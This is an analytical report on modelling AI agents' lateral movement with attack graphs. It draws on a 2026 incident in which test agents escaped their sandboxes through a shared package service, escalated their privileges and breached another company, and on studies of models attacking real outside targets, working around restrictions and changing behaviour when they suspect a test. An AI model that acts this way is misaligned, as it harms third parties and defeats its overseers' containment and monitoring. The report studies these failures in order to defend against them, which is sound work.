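Some of the facts that mattered later did not exist when the tests began. Agents created administrator accounts, and OpenAI's responders removed 22 of them on 20 July. Agents also left key material in the package service. On 19 July, after those agents had stopped running, agents from a different model in a separate test found the key material and used it to make themselves administrators again.

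Agents used the rights they had gained on 19 July to create new openings in the network, which could have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to traffic from the internet. Because of these changes, a grid of direct connections made that morning would have been wrong by the evening.

A graph can include a general rule that an administrator of the package service can create accounts there, but it cannot list the particular accounts in advance. New accounts and connections leave traces, and the responders who examined the service on 5 July found an unauthorised account. A new scan would have been useful then if it had covered anything agents might have left behind as well as the official configuration.

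The six steps in the table are easy to pick out in hindsight, but a graph of OpenAI's research network would have contained many other permitted connections to shared services, most of them harmless so far. Nobody has shown that an analyst would have ranked the connection to the package service near the top. The case for ranking it high is stronger than for the others because so many sandboxes depended on the service, and because OpenAI was using those sandboxes to run agents it had asked to carry out attacks.

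### OpenAI's conclusions and remedies

OpenAI draws two conclusions that could have come from the literature on attack graphs. It warns that agents can combine flaws, keys and access rights to open routes that checking each weakness separately might not reveal. It also says that withholding direct internet access was not enough, because shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links can provide "transitive paths" out of the intended environment. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet, but the agent went through the package service instead.

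The announced network changes follow from this:

- OpenAI is limiting outbound connections from its research clusters to approved destinations, and is closing alternative routes through shared services and connected systems.
- Technical controls forbid high-risk workloads any internet access, direct or transitive, apart from a service that supplies stored copies of internet content for specific purposes.
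- Independent firewalls enforce the limits, and further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries.
- High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with one layer of network isolation around the sandbox and a separate one around the cluster.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services. It has removed the package service from the research environment altogether.

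Applying the rule to transitive access is the most important change, because the rule then covers every route through the network and not just individual connections. It is also the hardest to verify. The service that supplies stored internet content is itself shared, so the new arrangement still depends on what that service will do for an agent and whether it has flaws. OpenAI plans to use its own models to attack its research environment regularly, which makes sense for a network whose connections change from day to day. So far, only OpenAI has publicly described these measures.

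The insistence on independent barriers is also well founded, because two barriers that depend on the same program give much less than double the protection. In June and July the package service carried the agents' software and messages and provided their route to the internet, so control of it undermined several restrictions at once.

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken or missing tools, and that this behaviour had become more frequent during one of the prototype's training runs. It plans to discourage the behaviour in training and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene. It has also shut down the prototype and restricted access to its weights.

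The changes to monitoring and response most directly address what went wrong in June. OpenAI is extending its automated review of agents' reasoning and actions to research workloads, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. It says this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but an alert had already reached the on-call staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the test run. Under the new rule, teams called to a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

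## Evaluations: what agents can do, what they tend to do and what safeguards stop

OpenAI ran its July test to measure how well its models could attack software. The test also inadvertently showed that hundreds of agents would attack another company for the sake of a test result, and that OpenAI's sandboxes would not contain them. Evaluators usually study these three questions separately. A capability evaluation measures whether an agent can do something when it tries. A propensity evaluation measures how often the agent does it without being asked. A safeguard evaluation measures whether restrictions and monitoring stop an agent that tries. METR divides the subject in much the same way, under the headings of means, motive and opportunity.

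| Kind | Example of a result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent reached the goal in 6 of 10 runs | Such an agent can do this on a network like the test network | Whether it would try, and whether anyone would stop it |
| Propensity | The agent attacked an unrelated target in 7% of runs | Such an agent sometimes does this in similar situations | How often it would do so elsewhere |
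| Safeguard | The safeguards stopped 20 attempts out of 20 | Attempts of this kind usually fail | Attempts that the testers did not make |

Multiplying the three results gives an overall chance of harm only if an agent's willingness to attack does not depend on its chance of success, and some of the evidence below suggests that the two are related.

### What agents can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well AI agents carry out multi-step attacks on cyber ranges. AISI describes these as controlled networks that simulate real systems. An agent receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it on its own.

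*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks. One is a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in compute improved the models' progress by roughly the same amount, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest amount of compute tested.

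According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, represent small, undefended networks in which the attacker starts with a foothold. That starting position is closer to that of a company's own agent than starting on the internet would be. AISI scores partial progress on The Last Ones by counting the steps each run completes, and plots the average against the number of tokens used (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

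In results from May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

AISI has since built harder ranges. It published its newest results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI spent five months on the network and built it with SpecterOps, an attack path vendor.

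| Model | Completed runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The results show that a model can get through a fairly well-defended network without help. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not measure what a member of the public could get these models to do. A safeguard evaluation would need to test whether a company's security staff would notice and intervene within 15 hours.

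Failures are harder to interpret than successes. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it was one of the two models that got into Hugging Face's systems in July. There it worked alongside a stronger prototype and hundreds of other agents that shared what they found, whereas a range normally tests one agent at a time. AISI warns that time limits can also make standard tests underestimate what an agent could do. If AISI had stopped every Zero Energy run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes.

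Capability results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. The next two models it reported on exceeded both trends.

### A chain of steps and a graph of alternatives

The Last Ones tests whether an agent can keep going. Suppose every one of its 32 steps had the same chance p of success and the agent had only one try at each. The chance of completing the chain would be

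p³²

Completing six in ten attempts corresponds to a success rate per step of p ≈ 0.984, and completing three in ten to p ≈ 0.963. In this simplified picture, raising the success rate per step by about two percentage points doubles the rate of complete attacks. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry them, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they explain why models with similar results on single tasks get different results on long chains.

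Very different results can produce the same average number of completed steps. If the average is 16 of 32, every run may have got stuck at the same place, or half the runs may have finished while the others achieved nothing. A defender would want to know which, because a step where every run gets stuck is a good place to put a safeguard.

In attack-graph terms, a fixed chain has only one route, so each step is a cut, meaning that blocking it stops the agent. A real network usually has other routes. An agent that fails at step 10 of a chain scores nine, even if a company's network would have had a way around that step. Similarly, a repair that stops an agent on a chain may achieve little in a network with three other routes.

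Alternative paths can also slow an agent down, since most of them lead nowhere useful. *RangeFactory* (2026) gives some idea of the effect. It sets each of 287 ordered attack chains in four versions of a network, for a total of 1,148 test ranges. The share of attacks completed fell by about ten percentage points between the smallest and largest networks for each of the four models tested.

In the same tests, all four models did substantially better when the testers told them which services to target and which known flaws those services had. Even then, one of them, GPT-5.6-Luna, completed only 23.5% of the attacks, with one attempt at each and a one-hour limit. An agent that has read a company's internal documentation is probably more like the informed attacker than the uninformed one, so testing agents without this information may make defences look stronger than they are.

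Zero Energy is closer to an attack graph than The Last Ones is, because the agent has to find its own route. But the number of solved runs doesn't describe the graph. Twelve successes by one route score the same as twelve by different routes, although a single repair might stop all twelve in the first case. To learn which repairs would block every route, an analyst would need to compare the routes taken in each run, then close some of them and test again.

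### What agents tend to do

After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than 100 times lower with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products than with the lighter, more generic instructions it gives research models. OpenAI describes the product software as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of its coding agent, Codex, in another.

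This is good evidence that the setting matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that the products are safe, because the same ratio can leave very different final rates. A 100-fold fall could be from 1% to 0.01% or from 50% to 0.5%, and the latter would still leave 50 compromises in 10,000 runs. "Can fall" also describes a possible reduction, not necessarily a typical one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the improvised message board the longer they were allowed to reason, so a short test could miss behaviour that appears late in a long task.

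#### The replay study

In July, while AISI was testing seven models on two ranges with internet access deliberately switched on, some of the models acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Mythos 5. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and described the maintainer as a simulated character while doing so. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

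An obvious explanation is that the model was mistaken about who was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the episode. During long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI system simulating the outside world.

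The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. The clarifications did not lower the attack rate, and with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. Yet after about four clarifications, it would more often than not say that the attack was harmful and out of bounds if the researchers stopped and asked it. A company that relied on interviewing this model about its intentions would have wrongly concluded from its correct answers that it would not continue the attack.

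When the summary also contained a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked much less often, in 3 of 25 replays. So it mostly obeyed an explicit prohibition, after ignoring facts that should have made one unnecessary. This fits reasonably well with OpenAI's finding about production instructions, though the models and tests were different. It also suggests that operators should not rely on a label such as "live customer system" in place of an explicit rule, although a rule that fails in 3 of 25 replays is not reliable either.

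Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded this habit, but have little direct evidence because they could not see how Anthropic trained the model.

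#### A hundred other scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented cybersecurity challenges. Each had an authorised target that the agent had failed to reach in earlier attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge and, when models held back, the main reason stated in their reasoning.

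| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

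The two models scored zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly judged that the attack was wrong or not part of its job, while GPT-5.5 mostly judged that it would not work. A more capable model that was otherwise like GPT-5.5 might well attack, so GPT-5.5's zero partly reflects its capability. Multiplying a propensity by a capability can therefore mislead, because improving the capability may also raise the propensity.

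Several of these models also suspected that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that someone was evaluating its alignment in only 2% of runs, but the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Their better scores may therefore reflect better values, better guesses about when they are being tested, or both. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate what it would do to a real target, because in 89% of its runs it stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated.

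Every scenario was a cybersecurity challenge, with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an agent that handles invoices would leave its assigned systems. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier AISI test that was closer to office work. AISI placed four models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of sabotage. It cautions that the method could miss a sophisticated model that sabotages its employer's work only when confident of success.

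#### Searching the records

Researchers can also study propensity by reviewing what agents have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and no incidents of similar severity that were new to Anthropic. In all four, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

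The search found four incidents in 481 million records, which establishes that such incidents happen and gives a minimum number. Four in 481 million is not a useful rate, because most of those records come from work in which the agent had no opportunity to break into anything. An earlier search missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of records.

In October 2026, Anthropic published another review, covering unintended actions that Claude had taken on live websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These cases matter for lateral movement because an agent that works around restrictions will explore more of the attack graph than one that stops and asks.

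### What safeguards stop, and what a graph could add

AISI now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected. A safeguard evaluation tests this by deliberately introducing bad behaviour, usually by having people or models attack the safeguards. It therefore does not depend on estimates of how likely models are to misbehave, which are less certain than estimates of what models can do or what safeguards stop.

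Testing a safeguard on old records takes less work than running new tests. OpenAI took an automatic reviewer that it offers to customers and ran it on records of some of the agents' activity from July. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. This suggests that it recognises actions like these, but doesn't show that it would have stopped the intrusion. The agents might have acted differently with the reviewer present, and a person can overlook or misjudge a flag, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

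An attack graph could help plan such a test in a few ways, each with some basis in published work.

Delaney and colleagues want companies to report tests in which the model has its normal level of access. An attack graph of accounts, keys and connections could set the starting access for these tests by showing what that level is, including rights the agent holds through forgotten group memberships.

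It could also name the protected goals. OpenAI plans to attack its own network to test its "security invariants", properties that should always hold. One is its new ban on transitive internet access, which has the same form as the properties that Sheyner's group gave to a model checker. Anthropic argues that documented cases of misbehaviour give "concrete anchor points" to otherwise abstract threat models, so past incidents are a sensible source of goals and steps.

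Finally, testers could use a graph to record which classes of path they had tried. They could report how many attempts they made through each class, such as routes through shared services or through private network links, both of which OpenAI warns about. Li and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they tested each of KnotScryer's 612 chains of skills. Nobody appears to have published a safeguard evaluation that measures its coverage against an attack graph for an agent with access to a whole company network. It is unknown whether such an evaluation would find more problems than experienced testers working without a graph.

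### Why covering every path is not enough

Testing every path is often impractical. If an attack has five stages with three alternatives each, there are only 15 steps but 3⁵ = 243 paths. Testing each step once is quick, but it can miss problems that arise when steps are combined, such as a monitor that detects two actions separately but not in sequence. A compromise is to group paths into classes and test examples from each, which assumes that the safeguards treat all paths in a class alike.

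Suppose a company nevertheless tests all 243, and the safeguards stop every attempt. The coverage is then

paths tested / paths in the graph = 243 / 243 = 100%

The denominator of the coverage figure includes only the paths that follow from the facts and rules entered into the graph. If the graph omits a shared service, testing every path in the graph still gives 100% coverage, even though the network has more paths. A more careful analyst who adds the service but has not yet tested it will report a lower figure for the same network.

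An attack path may still be open after safeguards have stopped every test attempt. If they stop 20 attempts out of 20, the real chance that an attempt gets through could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit holds only if the attempts resemble what the agent would do. An edge in a graph may stand for many different ways of taking the same step, and testers will have tried only some of them.

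According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic searched its internal evaluations in August and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox to reach external resources. But the four incidents in which Claude reached real systems happened in evaluations built by an outside partner, so no amount of testing Anthropic's sandbox would have covered them.

Models may be the best way to find paths missing from an attack graph. In one AISI project, a model found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user of a computing system reach other users' work and data. This cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI reports that its engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but that routine review would probably not have revealed it. An analyst can add such a path to the graph and test it from then on. If the model found no second path, that would be only weak evidence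 that none exists, particularly once a more capable model has replaced it.

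## Where the formalism fails when the attacker is the deployed system

Suppose a company draws an attack graph that starts from its procurement agent's account and finds no path to an altered contract. It is tempting to conclude that the agent cannot alter a contract. In the notation used for MulVAL, the graph establishes that

F ∪ R ⊬ g

where F is the set of facts about the network, R the set of rules for possible steps, and g the harmful outcome. The conclusion is about what will happen in the company, and it follows only if five premises are true:

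1. The facts and rules are complete.
2. The facts stay true for as long as the agent runs.
3. The agent needs access it does not have in order to do the harm.
4. If a path is missing only because a safeguard nearly always blocks it, attempts and safeguards are independent of one another.
5. Someone can name the harm in advance, and separate steps lead to it.

Analysts make similar assumptions about ordinary intruders, but an agent that works inside the network puts more strain on each of them.

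### The facts and rules are complete

An unrecorded software flaw breaks this premise. *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (2023) represents such a flaw as an extra edge that only the attacker knows, so a cut in the defender's graph may leave a path open in the attacker's. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) simulated defenders who could check only part of an attack graph, for example 75% of its nodes, against an attacker who knew all of it. The defenders did worse than they did with full knowledge.

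One reply is to stop asking whether unknown flaws exist and count how many an attack would need. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2014) call this count k, in *k-Zero Day Safety*. (Wang also led the 2008 work on step probabilities.) If seq(a) contains every attack sequence that reaches an asset a, and n(q) is the number of different unknown flaws that the sequence q uses, then

k(a) = the smallest n(q) for any q in seq(a)

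The method assumes that any program that accepts network connections may have an unknown flaw, and that exploiting the flaw may give the attacker any privilege on the host. The analyst therefore doesn't have to guess which flaws are likely.

In the paper's first example, an outer server and an inner server run the same remote-login program. The outer one also runs a web server, and a firewall blocks outside connections to the inner one. No program has a known flaw, so an ordinary attack graph shows no path to the inner server whether or not strangers may log in to the outer one, but the two cases differ when unknown flaws are counted.

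| Route to the inner server | Flaws needed if anyone may connect to the outer server's login program | Flaws needed if only listed machines may |
|---|---|---|
| Through the outer server's web software | 2 | 2 |
| Through the login program on both servers | 1 | 2 |
| Through the firewall | 2 | 2 |
| **k** | **1** | **2** |

The middle route needs only one flaw in the first case because the same flaw works on both servers. In the second case, the attacker also has to get past the list of permitted machines.

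The count k can be counterintuitive. In one example, running different software on three web servers doesn't raise k, because an attacker needs only one of them. Adding a backup server for an important machine can lower k, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on where the backup is placed.

Finding k is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every graph. Wang and colleagues show that checking whether k exceeds a small fixed number takes only polynomial time. An administrator can use this check to find out whether the database would withstand any two unknown flaws.

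To use the metric, an analyst must enter insider access as a starting condition, and if every host might hold an insider, no network counts as safe. A company with one AI agent on one server can avoid this trivial result by entering only that server as the starting point, but this is harder for a company with agents on every laptop.

The metric also assumes that usable unknown flaws are scarce. Wang and colleagues reason that each one lasts only until someone discloses and fixes it, so an attacker is unlikely to have several at once that work on the same network. There were already exceptions, such as the Stuxnet worm, which used four. The agents in the July 2026 incident also found several. Wang and colleagues accept that a company needs a larger k when more unknown flaws are in circulation, but nobody can say how large it should be for a model that finds them easily.

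The metric treats all unknown flaws as equally likely, and its designers had not evaluated it in the field. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the metric, add in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that it assumes a complete attack graph. If the analyst has forgotten a shared service, k leaves out every route through it. The metric also misses a confused deputy that the rules don't describe, because such a service can do harm on a caller's behalf without having a flaw.

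So a high k is a good reason to prefer one network design to another, but it doesn't establish that the facts are complete.

### The facts stay true

A coding agent changes the network all day as part of its job, whereas intruders usually change it only after breaking in. Gekker and colleagues warn that agents will produce and modify software, configurations and infrastructure faster than people can review the changes. Some of those changes will alter the facts in an attack graph.

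The facts in an attack graph can also go out of date without any action by the agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) examines how a company could lose control of its internal coding agents. In one scenario, an administrator withdraws a permission while the agent still holds a credential issued before the change. A graph built from the updated policy will then leave out access that the agent still has.

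The simplest remedy is to repeat the analysis, which rarely takes too much computing time but may not be done often enough. If a company rebuilds its graph every 24 hours, the current graph is 12 hours old on average. In July 2026 agents went from one worker to several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours, so a daily graph could have missed most of the intrusion. A better remedy is to run the analysis before each planned change and reject any change that opens a forbidden path. This works only for changes that go through the official process, and only if the agent can't alter the records the analysis uses.

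#### Proofs in place of snapshots

A more ambitious remedy is to make some facts impossible to change from inside the agent's environment. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a property in every possible state, where testing covers only the states somebody tried. Gekker and colleagues propose it for the infrastructure around AI agents. Their suggested projects include:

- a proven limit on how much data an agent can send to outside networks
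- proven boundaries between the programs of agents that share infrastructure
- verified network configurations and verified hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart
- logs that are provably complete and unaltered

This kind of proof doesn't depend on what the agent writes or runs. If a hypervisor provably stops one virtual machine from reading another's memory, that remains true even if the agent rewrites every program in its own machine.

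Verifying software used to take too much work for most companies, but Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding agents to reduce that work. AWS already has one large verified system in commercial use, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates the virtual machines of different customers. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports about 330,000 lines of computer-checked models and proofs. The proofs show that one machine's private data stays hidden from the others, apart from permitted disclosures, and that operations on other machines cannot change it.

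The proofs do not yet cover hardware device management or some interrupt handling, which Becker and colleagues list as future work. The proofs also assume that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) work correctly, as Saidi notes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*.

Even a perfect hypervisor would probably not have contained the agents in July, because they left their sandboxes through a connection that OpenAI had permitted. A proof of containment would have to cover the service at the other end of that connection.

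*Containment Verification* (2026) verifies the software that carries out the agent's requests, so its proof does not depend on the model's abilities or intentions. The proof holds only if every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through that software. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes the same assumption, that nothing the agent does through files, network connections, shared memory or messages can change the protected system by another route.

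Somebody still has to establish that no such route exists. This is the completeness premise again, but it is more manageable because a short list of assumptions about one boundary is easier to check than a changing list of facts about a whole network. Gekker and colleagues make a similarly modest claim, that proofs can secure substantial parts of a system but can't remove every risk.

### Harm requires new access

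The procurement agent can approve a false payment with the access it already has. A graph whose goal is "the agent gains access to the finance system" is not useful here, because the agent meets that goal at the start.

Proofs about access don't help much either. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) runs teams of agents on seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof that each component can change only what its capabilities allow. Some attacks that made an agent send money still succeeded, because the agent had the capability to send money and that capability covered wrong payments as well as right ones.

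#### Combined permissions

Some of this harm comes from combinations of permissions, which a graph can represent if someone writes the right rules. In an example from *AgentGuardian* (2026), an agent saves sensitive data to a temporary file and then emails the file. Parisel uses least autonomy to look for such combinations across agents, and describes the result as a way to find arrangements that need closer control, such as an approval step, not as evidence that any data has flowed.

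Harm can also build up from repeating one permitted action, without combining different actions. Suppose an agent may approve payments of up to $1,000, and it approves 50 false payments of $900 each, costing the company $45,000. A monotone attack graph has a step for approving a payment and a condition that becomes true the first time the agent does so. The condition then stays true, so the other 49 payments add nothing to the graph.

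#### Effects

A model of effects asks what state the actions leave behind. *Owner-Harm* (2026) calls the company that deploys an agent its owner, and gives the owner a function U that assigns a value to every state of the environment. Actions that take the environment from state s₀ to state s′ harm the owner if they cause the change and

U(s′) < U(s₀)

All 50 payments count as harm under this definition, regardless of who had access to what. But the definition compares the owner's position with the state before the agent acted. If the agent earned the company $100,000 during the same period and diverted $45,000 of it, the owner would still be better off than at the start, so the diversion would not count as harm. The definition also requires a function that assigns a value to every possible state, which no company has.

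*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) compares the authority an action exercises with the authority the user granted. In its example, an agent deletes a user's account during a demonstration. The command is harmless as text and may be technically permitted, but permission to give a demonstration does not include permission to delete accounts. This definition would cover the diverted money, because nobody authorised the agent to take any. Applying it requires knowing what people meant to authorise, which they seldom write down in as much detail as the access settings.

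An attack graph can use either idea if the analyst defines goals as effects, such as "payments without a matching delivery exceed $10,000 in a week". The graph must then track a running total as well as yes-or-no conditions, which brings back some of the growth in size that monotonicity removed.

Undoing harmful actions is another option. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes a sandbox that groups an agent's actions into reversible units. Every reversal succeeded in the sandbox developers' own tests. A company can restore deleted files this way, but it can't recall a contract that a competitor has already read.

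### Attempts and safeguards are independent

In practice, "no path" often means "no likely path". An analyst leaves out a step because a safeguard stops it 99 times out of 100, and the goal disappears from the graph. That may be reasonable for one attempt, but an agent can try many times and a company may run many agents. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

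1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a safeguard works 99% of the time, the probability that it fails at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63.

The 63% figure is unreliable because attempts by copies of the same model are not independent. Suppose a system accepts only one of 100 codes, and each of 100 agents gets one guess.

| How the agents choose | Chance that a given agent is right | Chance that at least one is right |
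|---|---|---|
| All try the same code | 1% | 1% |
| Each picks a code at random | 1% | 63% |
| They divide the codes among themselves | 1% | 100% |

Testing one agent at a time would give 1% in every case, so it could not distinguish between them. Identical models with identical instructions may behave as in the first row, while agents that exchange messages can come close to the last row. Gekker and colleagues list advantages an AI attacker has over a human one, including the ability to coordinate with copies of itself and to run thousands of probes in parallel.

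If the 100 agents guess independently and keep the answer to themselves, one gets in on average, but if the first to succeed tells the others, they can all get in as soon as they are allowed another try. In July 2026, agents shared credentials this way on their message board.

Dependence between attempts can also help the defenders. One failed attempt may set off an alarm that leads the company to stop every agent, which prevents later attempts. This only helps if people act on the alarm, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June.

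#### Two safeguards with the same blind spot

A company that multiplies two reviewers' miss rates may underestimate how many harmful requests get past both. If one reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests and the other misses 5%, multiplying gives 0.5%. But if the second reviewer misses only requests that the first also misses, 5% get past both, which is ten times as many.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use these error rates as an example and give the general formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the chance that both reviewers accept the same false claim is

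p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one study, 15 openly available models judged whether fixed statements were true, and the researchers examined both the models' answers and simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula then gives joint error rates of about 2.9% and 2.2%. Mixing families lowers the joint error rate a little, but both figures are more than four times the 0.5% expected if the errors were independent.

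The measured benefit of mixing families was just as small. Both members of a same-family pair accepted 9.8% of the false statements, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With a second kind of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than family when choosing a checker.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same basic design. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) illustrates the effect with ten AI judges, eight of which agree. If three of the eight share a blind spot, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that nine leading models used as judges provided about as much independent information as two.

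These studies concern statements and preferences, but reviewing an agent's request to change a firewall is a different task. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may be even more correlated when one model checks another's work.

Shared errors are hard to detect because agreement looks the same whether both reviewer models are right or both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They give both models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, both have wrongly accepted the false one. In a hypothetical case where two models share errors on 10 of 100 pairs, the test reveals 6. It misses the other 4 because at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

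#### AI reviewers and human reviewers

Gekker and colleagues argue that requiring a second person to approve a sensitive action works because the two people know different things and make relatively uncorrelated mistakes. Two AI agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, and both may fall for the same misleading text. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend against relying on one agent's review of another as a main safeguard. They expect human review, limits built into hardware, or formal verification to be more independent.

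The argument is convincing for a small number of important decisions. It is weaker for thousands of routine ones, because Gekker and colleagues themselves predict that people who must approve agents' actions all day will tire and start approving everything. If two tired people approve the same requests, their errors are correlated too. Human reviewers also don't judge an agent's work entirely independently of the agent. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and may confirm the explanation instead of checking the code.

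Long before language models, software engineers tried to make critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. This method assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify it at the very high reliability such systems need. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards to get a one-in-a-million chance that they all fail has the same difficulty.

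### The harm has a name, and separate steps lead to it

An attack graph needs a goal that is either met or not met, such as "the agent can alter a contract". Some of the outcomes that worry people most have no clear moment when they become true. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside a company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm, and every part of that definition is a matter of degree.

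Suppose a company's reviewers can properly check 100 changes a week, and its agents begin by submitting 100. If the number of submissions grows by 10% a month, the reviewers can properly check less than half of them after eight months and less than a third after a year. The company loses control gradually, without anyone breaking a rule or any single change causing the loss.

Carlucci and colleagues explain why the usual methods do not suit loss of control. They consider dividing a threat into steps and giving each a probability workable for cyber attacks by people, because MITRE's ATT&CK supplies the steps and past intrusions supply some of the probabilities. For loss of control, they found no established list of steps, no catastrophic cases to count, and only immature measurements of how models tend to behave. Engineers use fault trees and event trees to trace accidents to a failed part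 and an initiating event, but a gradual loss of control may have neither.

Part of this objection is already out of date. The paper that raised it appeared in June 2026, and in July Google DeepMind published a catalogue of AI insider tactics based on ATT&CK. The July incident was also a loss of control in fairly distinct steps. Attack graphs therefore remain suitable for some losses of control, and the objection applies mainly to gradual ones.

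#### Three methods from safety engineering

For gradual cases, Carlucci and colleagues turned to methods that aviation and other hazardous industries use to study accidents in which every part works but the parts combine badly. They applied three of these methods to an imaginary AI company with an internal coding agent, which they based on public documents.

| Method | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|
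| System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Is the published plan for control complete? | Several important duties have no named owner |
| Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | How could an action meant to keep control fail to do so? | The right order can come too late |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Could controls that work as designed still wear away? | Four patterns of gradual decline |

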